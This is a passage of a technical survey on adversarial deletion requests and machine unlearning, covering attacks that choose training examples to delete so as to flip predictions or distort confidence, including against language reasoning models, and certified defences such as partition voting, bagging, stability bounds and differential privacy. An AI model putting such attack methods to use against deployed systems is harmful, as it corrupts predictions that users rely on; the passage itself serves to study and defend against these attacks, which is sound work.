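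The SISA results don't show how many deletions it would take to change an ordinary classifier's prediction. Each SISA model trains on fewer examples, so each example has more influence on that model. The adversary in these tests can also inspect the trained models before choosing what to delete, and SISA leaves the models for unaffected shards in place. The chosen deletions may therefore work only for that division of the data and those models, much like the attacks in the first section that rely on a known random seed. If the operator divided the data afresh and retrained every model, the same deletions might fail.

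Huang and colleagues compared approximate and exact unlearning more directly, although they measured overall error rather than the prediction on one target. They drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each by gradient ascent, an approximate method. Unlearning the most harmful set raised the error on the remaining training data to 30.9 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set. With exact unlearning, even the worst of 500 random sets of each size did little harm, though larger sets did slightly more. Removing ten images out of 50,000 hardly affects a retrained model's overall accuracy, so most of the damage in the first experiment must come from gradient ascent itself.

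Approximate unlearning can fail even without an adversary. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, deleted random training examples from three image datasets. Retrained models lost almost no accuracy when up to 30 per cent of the data was deleted, while SISA's accuracy declined steadily. Fisher unlearning adds noise to the parameters according to how sensitive the predictions are to them. After it was used to delete 5 per cent of the data, the CIFAR-10 model gave every image the same class and was right 10 per cent of the time. An attack on such a model would appear to succeed for nearly every target, whichever examples the adversary chose.

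The retrained models were resilient to random deletions, but deletions chosen to change a particular prediction might still succeed. Two of the three models started from pre-trained weights, which probably made them less dependent on the deleted images.

### Attacks on confidence and reasoning

An adversary may want to change how confident a model is without changing its answer. This could matter to a clinic that sends a scan to a doctor only when its classifier is unsure. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose deletions that make a model too confident or not confident enough on selected targets. The adversary searches the targets' nearest neighbours in the training set for a group of points whose unlearning update moves the parameters in the direction that most distorts the targets' confidence.

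A victim who checks only for changed labels would miss this attack, which distorts the model's confidence. The damage shows up in calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, calibration error was 0.10 before the attack and stayed there after random deletions, but rose to 0.34 after deletions the attacker chose. These tests used a first-order unlearning method, but the same requests also distorted confidence when the victim used SISA, so errors in approximate unlearning can't be the whole explanation.

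In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a wrong answer and another language model judged the reasoning consistent with that answer. To choose the deletions, the researchers compared the gradient of each fine-tuning example with the gradient of the adversary's goal. In its simplest form, this comparison is an influence score without the Hessian, and the scores add up across examples.

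One study tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, deleting 1 to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting chosen examples flipped more answers than deleting random ones. Adding adversarial text to the examples in the deletion request worked even better, but it makes the request false.

Chen and colleagues call their deletion attack "exact" because it removes real, unaltered examples. But the unlearning is approximate in every test, and they don't compare the results with those of retraining. The experiments therefore show that someone can exploit these unlearning methods, but they don't show how many fine-tuning examples an answer depends on.

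In the black-box version, the adversary chooses tweets from a separate dataset and asks the victim model to unlearn them, although it was trained on film reviews. This isn't a deletion attack, because the tweets were never in the training data and the request would have no effect on retraining. The transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94 are relative to the highest success rate in the comparison, so they don't mean that 85 or 94 per cent of attacks succeeded.

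### Who asks for deletion

Researchers often test unlearning on random deletions, but real people have reasons for their requests and sometimes act together. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) uses theory and simulated requests to study how much this difference matters.

In the simplest model, the training set contains several copies of each type of input, all with the same label. The best learner memorises the label of every type it has seen and guesses at random between two classes for the rest. Deleting only some copies of a type has no effect, because the learner can still memorise the label from one remaining copy. To change the prediction for a target, the adversary must therefore delete every copy of its type, and even then the guess has only a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. If each copy belongs to a different person, the prediction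 stays the same as long as one of them doesn't request deletion.

Knowing the dataset makes an attack more effective. Suppose there are two types of example, each with N/2 copies on average, and the adversary can delete N/2 examples. For large N, each type has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely. An adversary who knows the counts can pick the smaller type and succeeds about three times in four, while one who has to guess succeeds half the time. In this example, people who share information about the training set do 1.5 times as much expected damage.

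Watching the model change after each request can also help requesters, but only if they don't already know the whole dataset. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that, when the operator retrains, someone who knows the whole dataset can follow the best strategy without feedback, because they could in principle work out the effect of every request in advance.

Finding the best strategy takes too much computation in practice, but an attacker can do much more damage by updating the choice of deletions after each retraining. Cianfarani and Cohen trained networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. They ranked the images by approximate Shapley value, which is an image's average contribution to accuracy across many possible training sets. Deleting the highest-ranked images left test accuracy at 81.6 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for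 random requests. When they recomputed the ranking after each batch, accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent. Recomputing influence scores gave the same advantage in the section on predicting deletions.

The experiment also simulated people who ask for deletion because the model classifies their data too confidently, or because an attacker could tell that their data was in the training set. These requests did about as much damage as random ones. Requests made out of ordinary privacy concerns therefore threaten overall accuracy much less than a coordinated campaign does, although the experiment didn't measure the effect on single predictions.

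The results also depended on the unlearning method. The same requests reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all with SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the new model to imitate the old one except on the deleted examples. Approximate unlearning can therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of missing data.

### What an operator can refuse, delay or replace

The GDPR sets conditions on the right to erasure, although Zhao and colleagues describe the right as unconditional. As adopted in 2016, the regulation grants erasure on certain grounds, for example when a person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, or when the organisation no longer needs the data. The organisation can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, defend a legal claim, or carry out scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it can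 request proof of identity. It can also refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, if it can show that they are.

An operator cannot refuse an erasure request solely because it would make a commercial model less accurate. An adversary who asks for the erasure of their own genuine data may therefore have a valid claim, and the operator will rarely know the motive. Each exception to the right to erasure covers only the purpose that justifies it. For example, a bank that must keep a loan record for its auditors doesn't gain the right to keep training a classifier on it.

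Refusing false requests is easier to justify, since there is no data to erase. Some other defences that Liu and colleagues survey are more doubtful, because they could deny erasure to an honest person whose record is unusual. One denies a request if the model's performance on the data to be deleted differs too much from its performance on clean data. Another removes examples from a request if their gradients are unusual for their class.

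Operators can delay deletion requests for a limited time. The GDPR requires erasure without undue delay and a response within one month, which the organisation can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. California allows 45 days, extendable once by another 45. Operators can therefore process requests in batches, so the adversary can't see the effect of each one before choosing the next. Batching also gives outsiders fewer updated models to compare, which matters because even perfect retraining can expose the data of people who never asked for deletion (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*). But delay doesn't change which examples are eventually deleted, so it won't stop an adversary who already knows which deletions will change the prediction.

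Unlike the victim of a secret omission attack, the operator knows from the requests exactly which examples will be deleted. Before releasing the new model, the operator can compare the new model's predictions with the old model's and have a person review any suspicious changes.

Another option is to replace the deleted examples. Jasiorski and colleagues keep part of the data in reserve and, after each deletion, train the model on the most similar reserved example, which they call "healing". In their main test, they reserved 30 per cent of the data and deleted 25 images of one class. On CIFAR-10, Fisher unlearning reduced the model's accuracy to 67 per cent, and three more training passes over the remaining data and the replacements raised it to 91 per cent, about the same as retraining. Most of the recovery probably came from the extra training, since training on only the remaining data worked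 almost as well, and sometimes better.

Jasiorski and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so it is unclear how well replacement protects a single prediction. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, each replacement A that is closer to the target than the decisive B cancels one deletion. The spare examples would have given just as much protection if the operator had included them from the start, and the model could have learned from them in the meantime. The advantage of holding them back is that the adversary can't see them when planning the attack.

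## Guarantees from training many models on separate parts of the data

The methods so far mostly give upper bounds on the number of deletions needed to flip a prediction. It is hard to certify that a given number is too few to flip a neural network's prediction, because nobody can work out how every possible deletion would change the trained network. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this problem by limiting how much of the classifier any one training example can affect.

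### One vote per part

Their method works as follows, with k now standing for the number of parts:

1. A hash of each training example's contents assigns it to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder.
2. The learner trains a separate classifier on each part.
3. Each classifier votes on the target, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

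SISA splits its data in much the same way, but in order to make unlearning faster.

The guarantee follows from counting votes. Deleting one example changes one part. The other k − 1 parts stay the same, and so do their classifiers and votes. At worst, the affected classifier switches from the winning class A to its rival B. A then loses a vote and B gains one, so A's lead shrinks by 2. After b deletions, at most b votes have changed and the lead has shrunk by at most 2b. The prediction therefore survives any b deletions if, for every rival class B,

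2b ≤ votes for A − votes for B − t,

where t is 0 if A wins ties against B and 1 if it loses them.

Suppose there are 250 parts, and class A gets 150 votes, class B gets 90 and the other classes get 10 in total. After any 29 deletions, A still has at least 121 votes and B has at most 119, so the prediction cannot change to B. A thirtieth deletion could tie them at 120, and the prediction would then stay A only if ties go to A.

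The proof works for any learner and any way of choosing the deletions. Deleting any number of examples from one part changes at most one vote. Exact copies of an image have the same hash, so they all fall in the same part, and deleting all of them takes at most one vote from A.

### What the proof requires

The part an example goes into must depend only on the example itself. Suppose the victim instead put the first 200 of 50,000 examples in part 1, the next 200 in part 2, and so on. Deleting the first example would move every later one up a place. Each part except the last would lose its first example and gain one from the next part, so a single deletion could change all 250 votes.

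Each classifier's training must also depend only on its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and use the part's number as the random seed, so an unchanged part always produces the same classifier. They also corrected the image rescaling in the code they built on. It used averages from the whole training set, so one deletion would have slightly changed the input to every classifier.

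Replacing an example can change two votes, twice as many as deleting one. A replacement is a deletion and an insertion, and the new example may fall in a different part from the old one. In the example with 250 parts, the guarantee therefore covers 29 deletions but only 14 replacements.

Levine and Feizi's second method gives much larger guarantees, but only against flipped labels. It certifies half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flips, because all its classifiers share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. Flipping a label leaves those features unchanged, but deleting an image could change them for every classifier at once, so the guarantee doesn't cover deletion.

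### The first results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the table, a change is one insertion or one deletion.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93.4% | 509 |
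| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 44.5% | – |
| GTSRB | 50 | 74% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 36% | 55.9% | 4 |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly, so it has no entry where accuracy is below 50 per cent.

Using more parts raises the maximum guarantee, because the lead can't exceed the number of parts, k, and the guarantee can't exceed k/2. But each classifier then has less data, so the classifiers make more mistakes and their votes are more divided. On MNIST, which is easy to learn from a few examples, 3,000 parts give a larger guarantee than 1,200. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers the accuracy and the median guarantee.

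The guarantee of 9 for CIFAR-10 and the estimate in *Datamodels* that 250 deletions flip half of the predictions describe different classifiers. The guarantee is for a vote with an accuracy of 70 per cent, whereas *Datamodels* attacked a single network with an accuracy of 93 per cent. The two figures therefore cannot be treated as lower and upper bounds on the same number.

### Overlapping parts and run-off votes

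*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the classifiers share training data. The method splits the training set into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd classifiers. Each classifier still sees about 1/k of the data, and each example still affects 1/k of the votes.

The gain comes from counting more precisely how far each deletion can narrow A's lead over B. When each example reaches only one classifier, the adversary can make every deletion in a part whose classifier votes for A, and each deletion may narrow the lead by the full 2. In Finite Aggregation, a deletion affects d classifiers, and some of them probably vote for B already. Each affected classifier can narrow the lead by 2 if it votes for A, by 1 if it votes for a third class and by 0 if it votes for B. The certificate adds up these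 amounts for each small part and assumes that the adversary deletes from the parts with the largest totals.

With d = 16, the example with 250 parts uses 4,000 classifiers. If the vote splits in the same proportions, A has 2,400 votes, B has 1,440 and the others have 160, so A leads by 960. A deletion affects 16 classifiers and could narrow the lead by 32 if they all switched from A to B. Averaged over all the small parts, the most a deletion could narrow the lead is about 20. If B wins ties, the guarantee lies between 29 and 48 deletions, depending on how evenly A's votes are spread across the small parts.

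In tests, Finite Aggregation raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, without noticeably lowering accuracy. The method requires d times as much training. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) reports that training for CIFAR-10 with 250 parts takes about 3 hours on one graphics processor, or 47 hours with d = 16.

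Rezaei and colleagues improve the vote by adding a run-off between the two leading classes, A and B. Classifiers that chose another class in the first round also score A and B, so in the run-off each votes for whichever it scores higher. Suppose A gets 100 of 250 first-round votes, B gets 60 and eight other classes share 90. A leads by 40, which guarantees that A still wins after 19 deletions, even if B wins ties. If 60 of the other 90 classifiers score A above B, A wins the run-off by 160 to 90, and a lead of 70 would raise the guarantee to 34 deletions. The final guarantee can be lower than 34 because it must also cover attacks on the first round, in which the adversary might eliminate A or replace B with a stronger opponent.

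The following results are for CIFAR-10 with k = 50. For the last two rows, Rezaei and colleagues trained several classifiers on each part with different seeds and averaged their scores before the vote.

| Method | Classifiers trained | Certified against 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
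| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Separate parts with run-off, 16 seeds | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Separate parts with run-off, 32 seeds | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The last method also certifies 51.8 per cent of images against 18 changes, twice the original median of 9. This seems to be the best published figure for insertions and deletions on CIFAR-10. It deserves some caution, because doubling the number of seeds from 16 to 32 adds 20 percentage points at 20 changes on CIFAR-10 but less than half a point on GTSRB. Something besides the number of seeds may therefore explain the larger gain.

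Progress on MNIST has been smaller. With 1,200 parts, the run-off method certifies 45 per cent of images against 500 changes. The best result is still the original one, which used 3,000 parts to certify half of the images against 509 changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes voting over parts as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

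### Random subsamples and a certificate for deletion alone

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) uses an older technique called bagging. Each classifier trains on m examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole training set. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a classifier trained on such a draw votes for class A and for class B. Bagging predicts the class with the highest probability.

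They give separate certificates for deletion, insertion and replacement. The one for deletion has a short proof. If the adversary deletes b of n examples, a draw from the original set avoids all of them with probability q = (1 − b/n)^m. Drawing from the reduced set is the same as drawing from the original set and discarding every draw that contains a deleted example. In the worst case, all the discarded draws would have voted for A. A's probability then becomes (p_A − (1 − q))/q and B's becomes p_B/q, so A still wins if

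1 − (1 − b/n)^m < p_A − p_B.

Discarding draws removes votes from A but adds none to B. When the adversary replaces examples, draws with the new examples take the place of the discarded ones and may all vote for B, so the left-hand side doubles.

For instance, if each classifier trains on 200 examples drawn from 50,000, and the vote shares are again 60 per cent for A and 36 per cent for B, the prediction withstands any 68 deletions, 53 insertions or 31 replacements. Splitting the same data into 250 separate parts also gives each classifier about 200 examples, but guarantees that the prediction withstands only 29 deletions.

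In practice the advantage shrinks, because nobody can train a classifier on every possible draw. Jia, Cao and Gong train 1,000 classifiers and use their votes to estimate the two probabilities. They require 99.9 per cent confidence that the guarantees for all 10,000 test images are correct, so they must allow a wide margin of error. In the example, that margin would reduce the gap they could rely on between A and B from 24 percentage points to about 6, and the guarantee from 68 deletions to about 16.

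Wang and colleagues report that training models on separate parts of the data certifies more than 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 changes and about 34 per cent against 20, compared with less than 40 and 25 per cent for random subsampling. But the subsampling figures also cover replacements, each counted as one change, so they understate the protection against deletion. Jia, Cao and Gong compared types of attack and found that their subsampling method certified the most images against deletion alone. Their main result is that 91.1 per cent of MNIST test images withstand 100 changes of any type.

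The bagging certificate also assumes that the adversary doesn't know the random seed. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a hash instead of random draws to choose each classifier's training data, which limits how many classifiers any one example can affect.

### The price in accuracy

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects that these methods may require training and storing thousands of models, running all of them for each prediction, and collecting thousands of times more data than one classifier needs. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examined these requirements on a larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes.

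They found that training time need not be a problem, because a classifier trained on less data can be smaller. They therefore divided the width of each network's layers by √k.

| Parts | Accuracy | Largest possible guarantee | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | – | 5.3 hours |
| 3 | 35.9% | 1 change | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 32.1% | 2 changes | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3 changes | 3.0 hours |
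| 9 | 23.6% | 4 changes | 2.9 hours |
| 16 | 18.3% | 8 changes | 2.9 hours |

Prediction did become slower. Classifying 50,000 images took 15 seconds with one model and up to two minutes with 16.

The loss of accuracy is much more serious. Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy by almost 17 percentage points and could guarantee a prediction against the deletion of one of the 1.28 million training examples. Guaranteeing a prediction against eight deletions took 16 parts and was possible only when all 16 classifiers agreed. The loss was smaller on an easier task, in which the model could name 100 candidate classes out of 1,000. Accuracy on that task was 97 per cent with one model and 83 per cent with 16 parts.

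Wang and Feizi also found that voting only partly makes up for weak classifiers. With 16 parts, a single classifier was right 10.9 per cent of the time and the vote 18.3 per cent. They therefore suggest choosing k by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples that one classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy. If 5,000 examples are enough and the victim has 50,000, k is ten and the guarantee covers at most five deletions. The victim can find the required number of examples by training one small classifier on a fraction of the data, without building the whole ensemble.

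On some tasks, the data can be split into only a few parts before the classifiers become inaccurate. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) split CIFAR-100 into ten parts, and the resulting classifiers were about 30 per cent accurate, compared with at least 70 per cent for a classifier trained on all the data.

Anything that helps a classifier learn from fewer examples lets the vote withstand more changes at the same accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, a 2022 paper that argues such voting is close to the best possible defence, trained the classifiers on more varied distortions of their images. On CIFAR-10, they then reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the data could be split into twice as many parts, and the vote withstood roughly twice as many changes. On GTSRB, it withstood more than three times as many. Jia,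 Cao and Gong greatly improved the guarantee on CIFAR-10 by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, but their guarantee holds only if the adversary can't tamper with the ImageNet data.

### Why the guarantee is usually too low

When the models are trained on separate parts of the data, restricting the adversary to deletion doesn't improve the guarantee, because the proof has to allow for a model whose vote switches from class A to class B when it loses a single example. Few real classifiers are that fragile on most inputs, so the ensemble's prediction probably withstands more deletions than the guarantee covers.

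Wang and Feizi found a similar gap with an attack that adds a black square to some training images, labels them all as one class, and later adds the square to test images. With 32 altered training images, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time against one model but 23 per cent of the time against 16 models trained on separate parts of the data. The guarantee for those 16 models could cover at most eight changes. The result shows that an adversary may need to alter more than one example to change a classifier's vote, although this attack alters images rather than deleting them.

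Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace the worst-case assumption with a calculation of how many label flips it would take to move each part's classifier to each other class. They then find the combination of changed votes that overturns the result with the fewest flips. With ten parts, the standard certificate can't cover more than five flips, while theirs covers 219 for half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. With 1,000 parts, theirs covers 173 for half of them.

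The same calculation would work for deletions if the victim knew how many deletions each classifier withstands. In the example with 250 parts, at least 30 votes have to change. If changing any one of them takes at least four deletions, flipping the prediction takes at least 120 deletions instead of 30. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the formula in the first section gives the exact number for each part. For neural networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation covers only label flips, and it relies on features that a deletion could change because they are learned from all the images.

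They also found that splitting the data can reduce robustness. Across several datasets and types of model, a single model trained on all the data had a much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type trained on parts. On CIFAR-10, some of the single model's predictions were still certified at 1,000 label flips, or 2 per cent of the training set. These models were unusually easy to analyse because the calculation treats them as infinitely wide networks and the CIFAR-10 model was strongly regularised, which limited each training example's influence. For such models, analysing training directly gives a better guarantee than splitting the data.

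## Guarantees for a single model: stability, privacy and bounds on training

A single model trained on all the data avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with voting, but any training example can affect it. To guarantee that a prediction won't change, we need a limit on how much a given number of deletions can change the model.

### Stability: how far deletions can move the parameters

A learner is stable if its parameters barely move when a few examples are missing. Zhao and colleagues, whose attack uses deletion requests, also state a bound of this kind. They make two assumptions about the loss of each training example:

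- It is Lipschitz with constant L, so moving the parameters by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. This limits how hard one example can pull on the model.
- It is strongly convex with constant M, so it curves upwards at a rate of at least M in every direction. This limits how far a given pull can move the minimum.

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss on all N examples, and θ′ those that minimise it after s deletions. Then

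‖θ̂ − θ′‖ ≤ 2Ls / (MN).

To see why, let r be the distance between θ̂ and θ′. The total loss on all N examples has its minimum at θ̂ and curves upwards at a rate of at least MN, so it is at least MNr²/2 higher at θ′. The loss on the remaining examples is no higher at θ′ than at θ̂, because θ′ minimises it. The loss on the s deleted examples must therefore be at least MNr²/2 higher at θ′, and each example adds at most Lr. So MNr²/2 ≤ sLr, and dividing by MNr/2 gives the bound.

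A linear classifier computes a score from its parameters and the input, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. For an input of length 1, the score changes by at most the distance the parameters move. Suppose N = 10,000, L = 1 and M = 0.01. Each deletion adds at most 2 / (0.01 × 10,000) = 0.02 to that distance. If the target's score is 0.5 away from zero, flipping its prediction takes at least 25 deletions, whichever examples the adversary picks.

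The two assumptions conflict if the parameters can take any value. A strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit away from its minimum, so its slope can't stay below L everywhere. Both assumptions can hold only in a region at most 2L/M across, which is 200 in this example.

Regularisation avoids the conflict. In logistic regression, the learner often adds a penalty of M/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector to the average loss. The penalty provides the strong convexity, so the loss itself only has to be Lipschitz. L is then the length of the longest training input. The bound of 2Ls/(MN) still holds, and it now applies to all parameter values. The example above could be a logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 and inputs of length at most 1.

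A stronger penalty raises M but also shrinks the scores. Once the penalty is strong, doubling it roughly halves every score. The guarantee depends on the product of M and the score, so strengthening the penalty further hardly improves the guarantee.

The bound is often far too low, because it assumes that every deleted example has a gradient of length L. In logistic regression, an example whose label the model gives a probability of 0.9 has a gradient only a tenth as long. If the total penalty stays the same after the deletion, the operator can use the trained model's actual gradients instead of L. The parameters then move by at most the sum of the deleted examples' gradient lengths, divided by MN. If no gradient is longer than 0.2, each deletion moves them by at most 0.002, and the guarantee rises to at least 250 deletions.

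Deep networks satisfy neither assumption. Their loss isn't convex in the weights, and its slope has no overall limit because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. The bound can still apply to a regularised final layer trained on frozen features, but only if the deleted examples weren't used to learn those features.

### Differential privacy: limiting each example with noise

Differential privacy limits the effect of each example by adding randomness to training. Its original purpose was to hide whether a particular person's data was in a dataset. A randomised learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ by the addition or removal of one example, and for any set E of possible models,

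P(A(S′) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε P(A(S) ∈ E) + δ.

A small ε means one example can barely change the probability of any outcome. The constant δ allows a small exception and is often zero in theory.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a limit on adversaries who can alter, add or delete examples. For deletion, let E be the set of models that give the target the wrong label, and let p be the probability of getting such a model from the full training set. With δ = 0, one deletion raises this probability to at most e^ε p. The same argument applies to the next deletion, so after s deletions the probability is at most e^(sε) p. Raising it from p to q therefore takes at least

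ln(q/p) / ε deletions.

Suppose the wrong label has a probability of 0.01 and the adversary wants to raise it to 0.5. With ε = 0.1, this takes at least ln(50) / 0.1 = 39.1 deletions, so 40. With ε = 1 the guarantee falls to 4 deletions, and with ε = 4 it falls to 1, which is no protection. If the wrong label starts at 0.3, even ε = 0.1 guarantees only 6 deletions.

A positive δ adds up over the deletions. Ma and colleagues' more general theorem gives an upper limit of

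e^(sε) p + δ (e^(sε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

In the first example, a δ of 0.00001 leaves the minimum at 40 deletions, while a δ of 0.001 lowers it to 33.

These limits don't require a convex loss, so they also apply to neural networks. But they concern the probability of a wrong label over the learner's random choices, not the prediction of a single trained model. They hold only against an adversary who doesn't know the random seed, like the weak adversary of Gao and colleagues in the first section.

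Some researchers define neighbouring training sets as sets of the same size that differ in one example. An ε calculated under this definition doesn't automatically cover deletion, for the same reason that a guarantee against replacement doesn't.

### What the noise does to accuracy

Output perturbation can make a learner private by training the model as usual and then adding noise to its parameters. The noise must be large enough to mask the effect of any one example. In the linear classifier above, one deletion moves the parameters by at most 0.02. If the classifier has 100 parameters, a standard form of noise for ε = 0.1 has an average length of 100 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 20. This noise typically shifts the score of an input of length 1 by about 2, four times the target's distance from the boundary.

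The noisy classifier would therefore get this target wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent takes at least ln(0.5/0.4) / 0.1 = 2.2 deletions, so the privacy guarantee covers only 2 deletions, whereas the stability bound covers 24 without any noise. Allowing a positive δ reduces the noise needed, but adding noise is still a poor way to protect an already stable learner's predictions against deletions. Differential privacy is more useful for learners that have no stability bound.

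The usual method of private training for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every training update. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that private training can introduce harmful biases, and that using it to meet unlearning guarantees often lowers performance too much.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners, though by altering training examples rather than deleting them. On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, altering 10 examples had little effect, and the attacks grew stronger as the number rose from 20 to 100. Even their best attack did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. They suggest that the attack may be too weak, or that the limit is loose because it doesn't take into account how the particular learner works. The limit on a wrong label's probability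 is certainly loose for large numbers of changes, since 100 changes at ε = 0.1 allow the probability to grow by a factor of 22,000.

The guarantee can weaken even faster under Rényi differential privacy, a variant that researchers often use to track privacy loss in noisy training. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives a rule that multiplies the privacy loss by 3^k for a group of k examples, or by 59,049 for ten examples. The rule is looser than necessary, because a factor of 3^k is enough for a group of 2^k examples. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) is a more recent attempt to derive poisoning guarantees from differential privacy.

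### Enclosing every possible training run

Sosnin and colleagues' method, Abstract Gradient Training, needs neither a convex loss nor added noise. It tracks a range for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached if up to s examples had been missing. Training starts from known parameters, so each range begins as a single point. Each training step then works as follows:

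1. For every example in the current batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient that any parameters within the ranges could produce.
2. For each parameter, find the highest possible average gradient by leaving out the s examples with the lowest upper limits. Find the lowest possible average by leaving out the s examples with the highest lower limits.
3. Move both ends of each parameter's range by the worst possible update.

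After the last step, the method calculates the lowest and highest score of each class for the target. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, deleting any s training points cannot change the prediction.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and five training examples with labels 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4. The loss is (θ − y)²/2, so the gradient for an example with label y is θ − y, and the gradients at the start are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4. Every batch contains all five examples, and the step size is 0.1. If at most one example may be removed, removing the one with gradient −2 gives the highest average gradient, 1, and removing the one with gradient 4 gives the lowest, −0.5. After one step, θ is therefore between −0.1 and 0.05.

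The second step gives a range from −0.205 to 0.11. Trying each deletion in turn shows that the true values lie between −0.19 and 0.095. The calculated range is too wide because the method combines the lowest value of θ with the highest gradient, which occurs only at the highest θ. The error grows with every step. After 50 steps, the calculated range is about 175 wide, while the true one is never wider than 1.5.

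Models with many parameters have another source of error because the method chooses the worst s deletions separately for each parameter, whereas a real adversary must delete the same examples for all of them. The method also allows s deletions in every batch, although the adversary has only s in total. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and that the ranges generally widen as networks get larger.

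The guarantee applies only if the victim retrains from the same starting parameters and keeps the remaining examples in the same order and batches.

The only deletion experiment in the paper uses the half-moons dataset, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. Sosnin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 3,000 points and mapped the inputs whose predictions they could guarantee for different budgets. The guarantees were strongest far from the decision boundary. Deletion, which introduces no new gradients, gave tighter bounds than altering inputs, flipping labels or replacing examples.

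In a test against flipped labels on MNIST, voting over 3,000 classifiers gave stronger guarantees than the method for every budget, but took about 20 hours of training instead of a few seconds. How many deletions the method can certify on real images remains an open question.

Sosnin and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, using these guarantees for unlearning. An operator who receives fewer deletion requests than the certified number could keep the old model online, because retraining wouldn't change any certified prediction.

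### Decision trees

A similar method works better on decision trees. A tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. At each point, the learner chooses the question that best separates the classes among the training examples that got that far. The input ends up in a final group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the most common label among the training examples there. Deleting examples can change the most common label in a leaf, or change which question the learner chooses and so send the target to a different leaf.

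*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that accounts for both effects. Like Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test in the first section, Antidote covers every removal of up to s examples, so its guarantees apply directly to deletion.

Antidote's introductory example has a training set of 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The tree splits them by whether they are at most 10. Seven of the nine numbers up to 10 are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. Checking every way to delete up to two examples would mean training 92 trees. Antidote instead proves that, after any such deletion, the same split remains one of the best and the share of white examples among the numbers up to 10 stays between 5/7 and 1, so the tree still classifies 5 as white.

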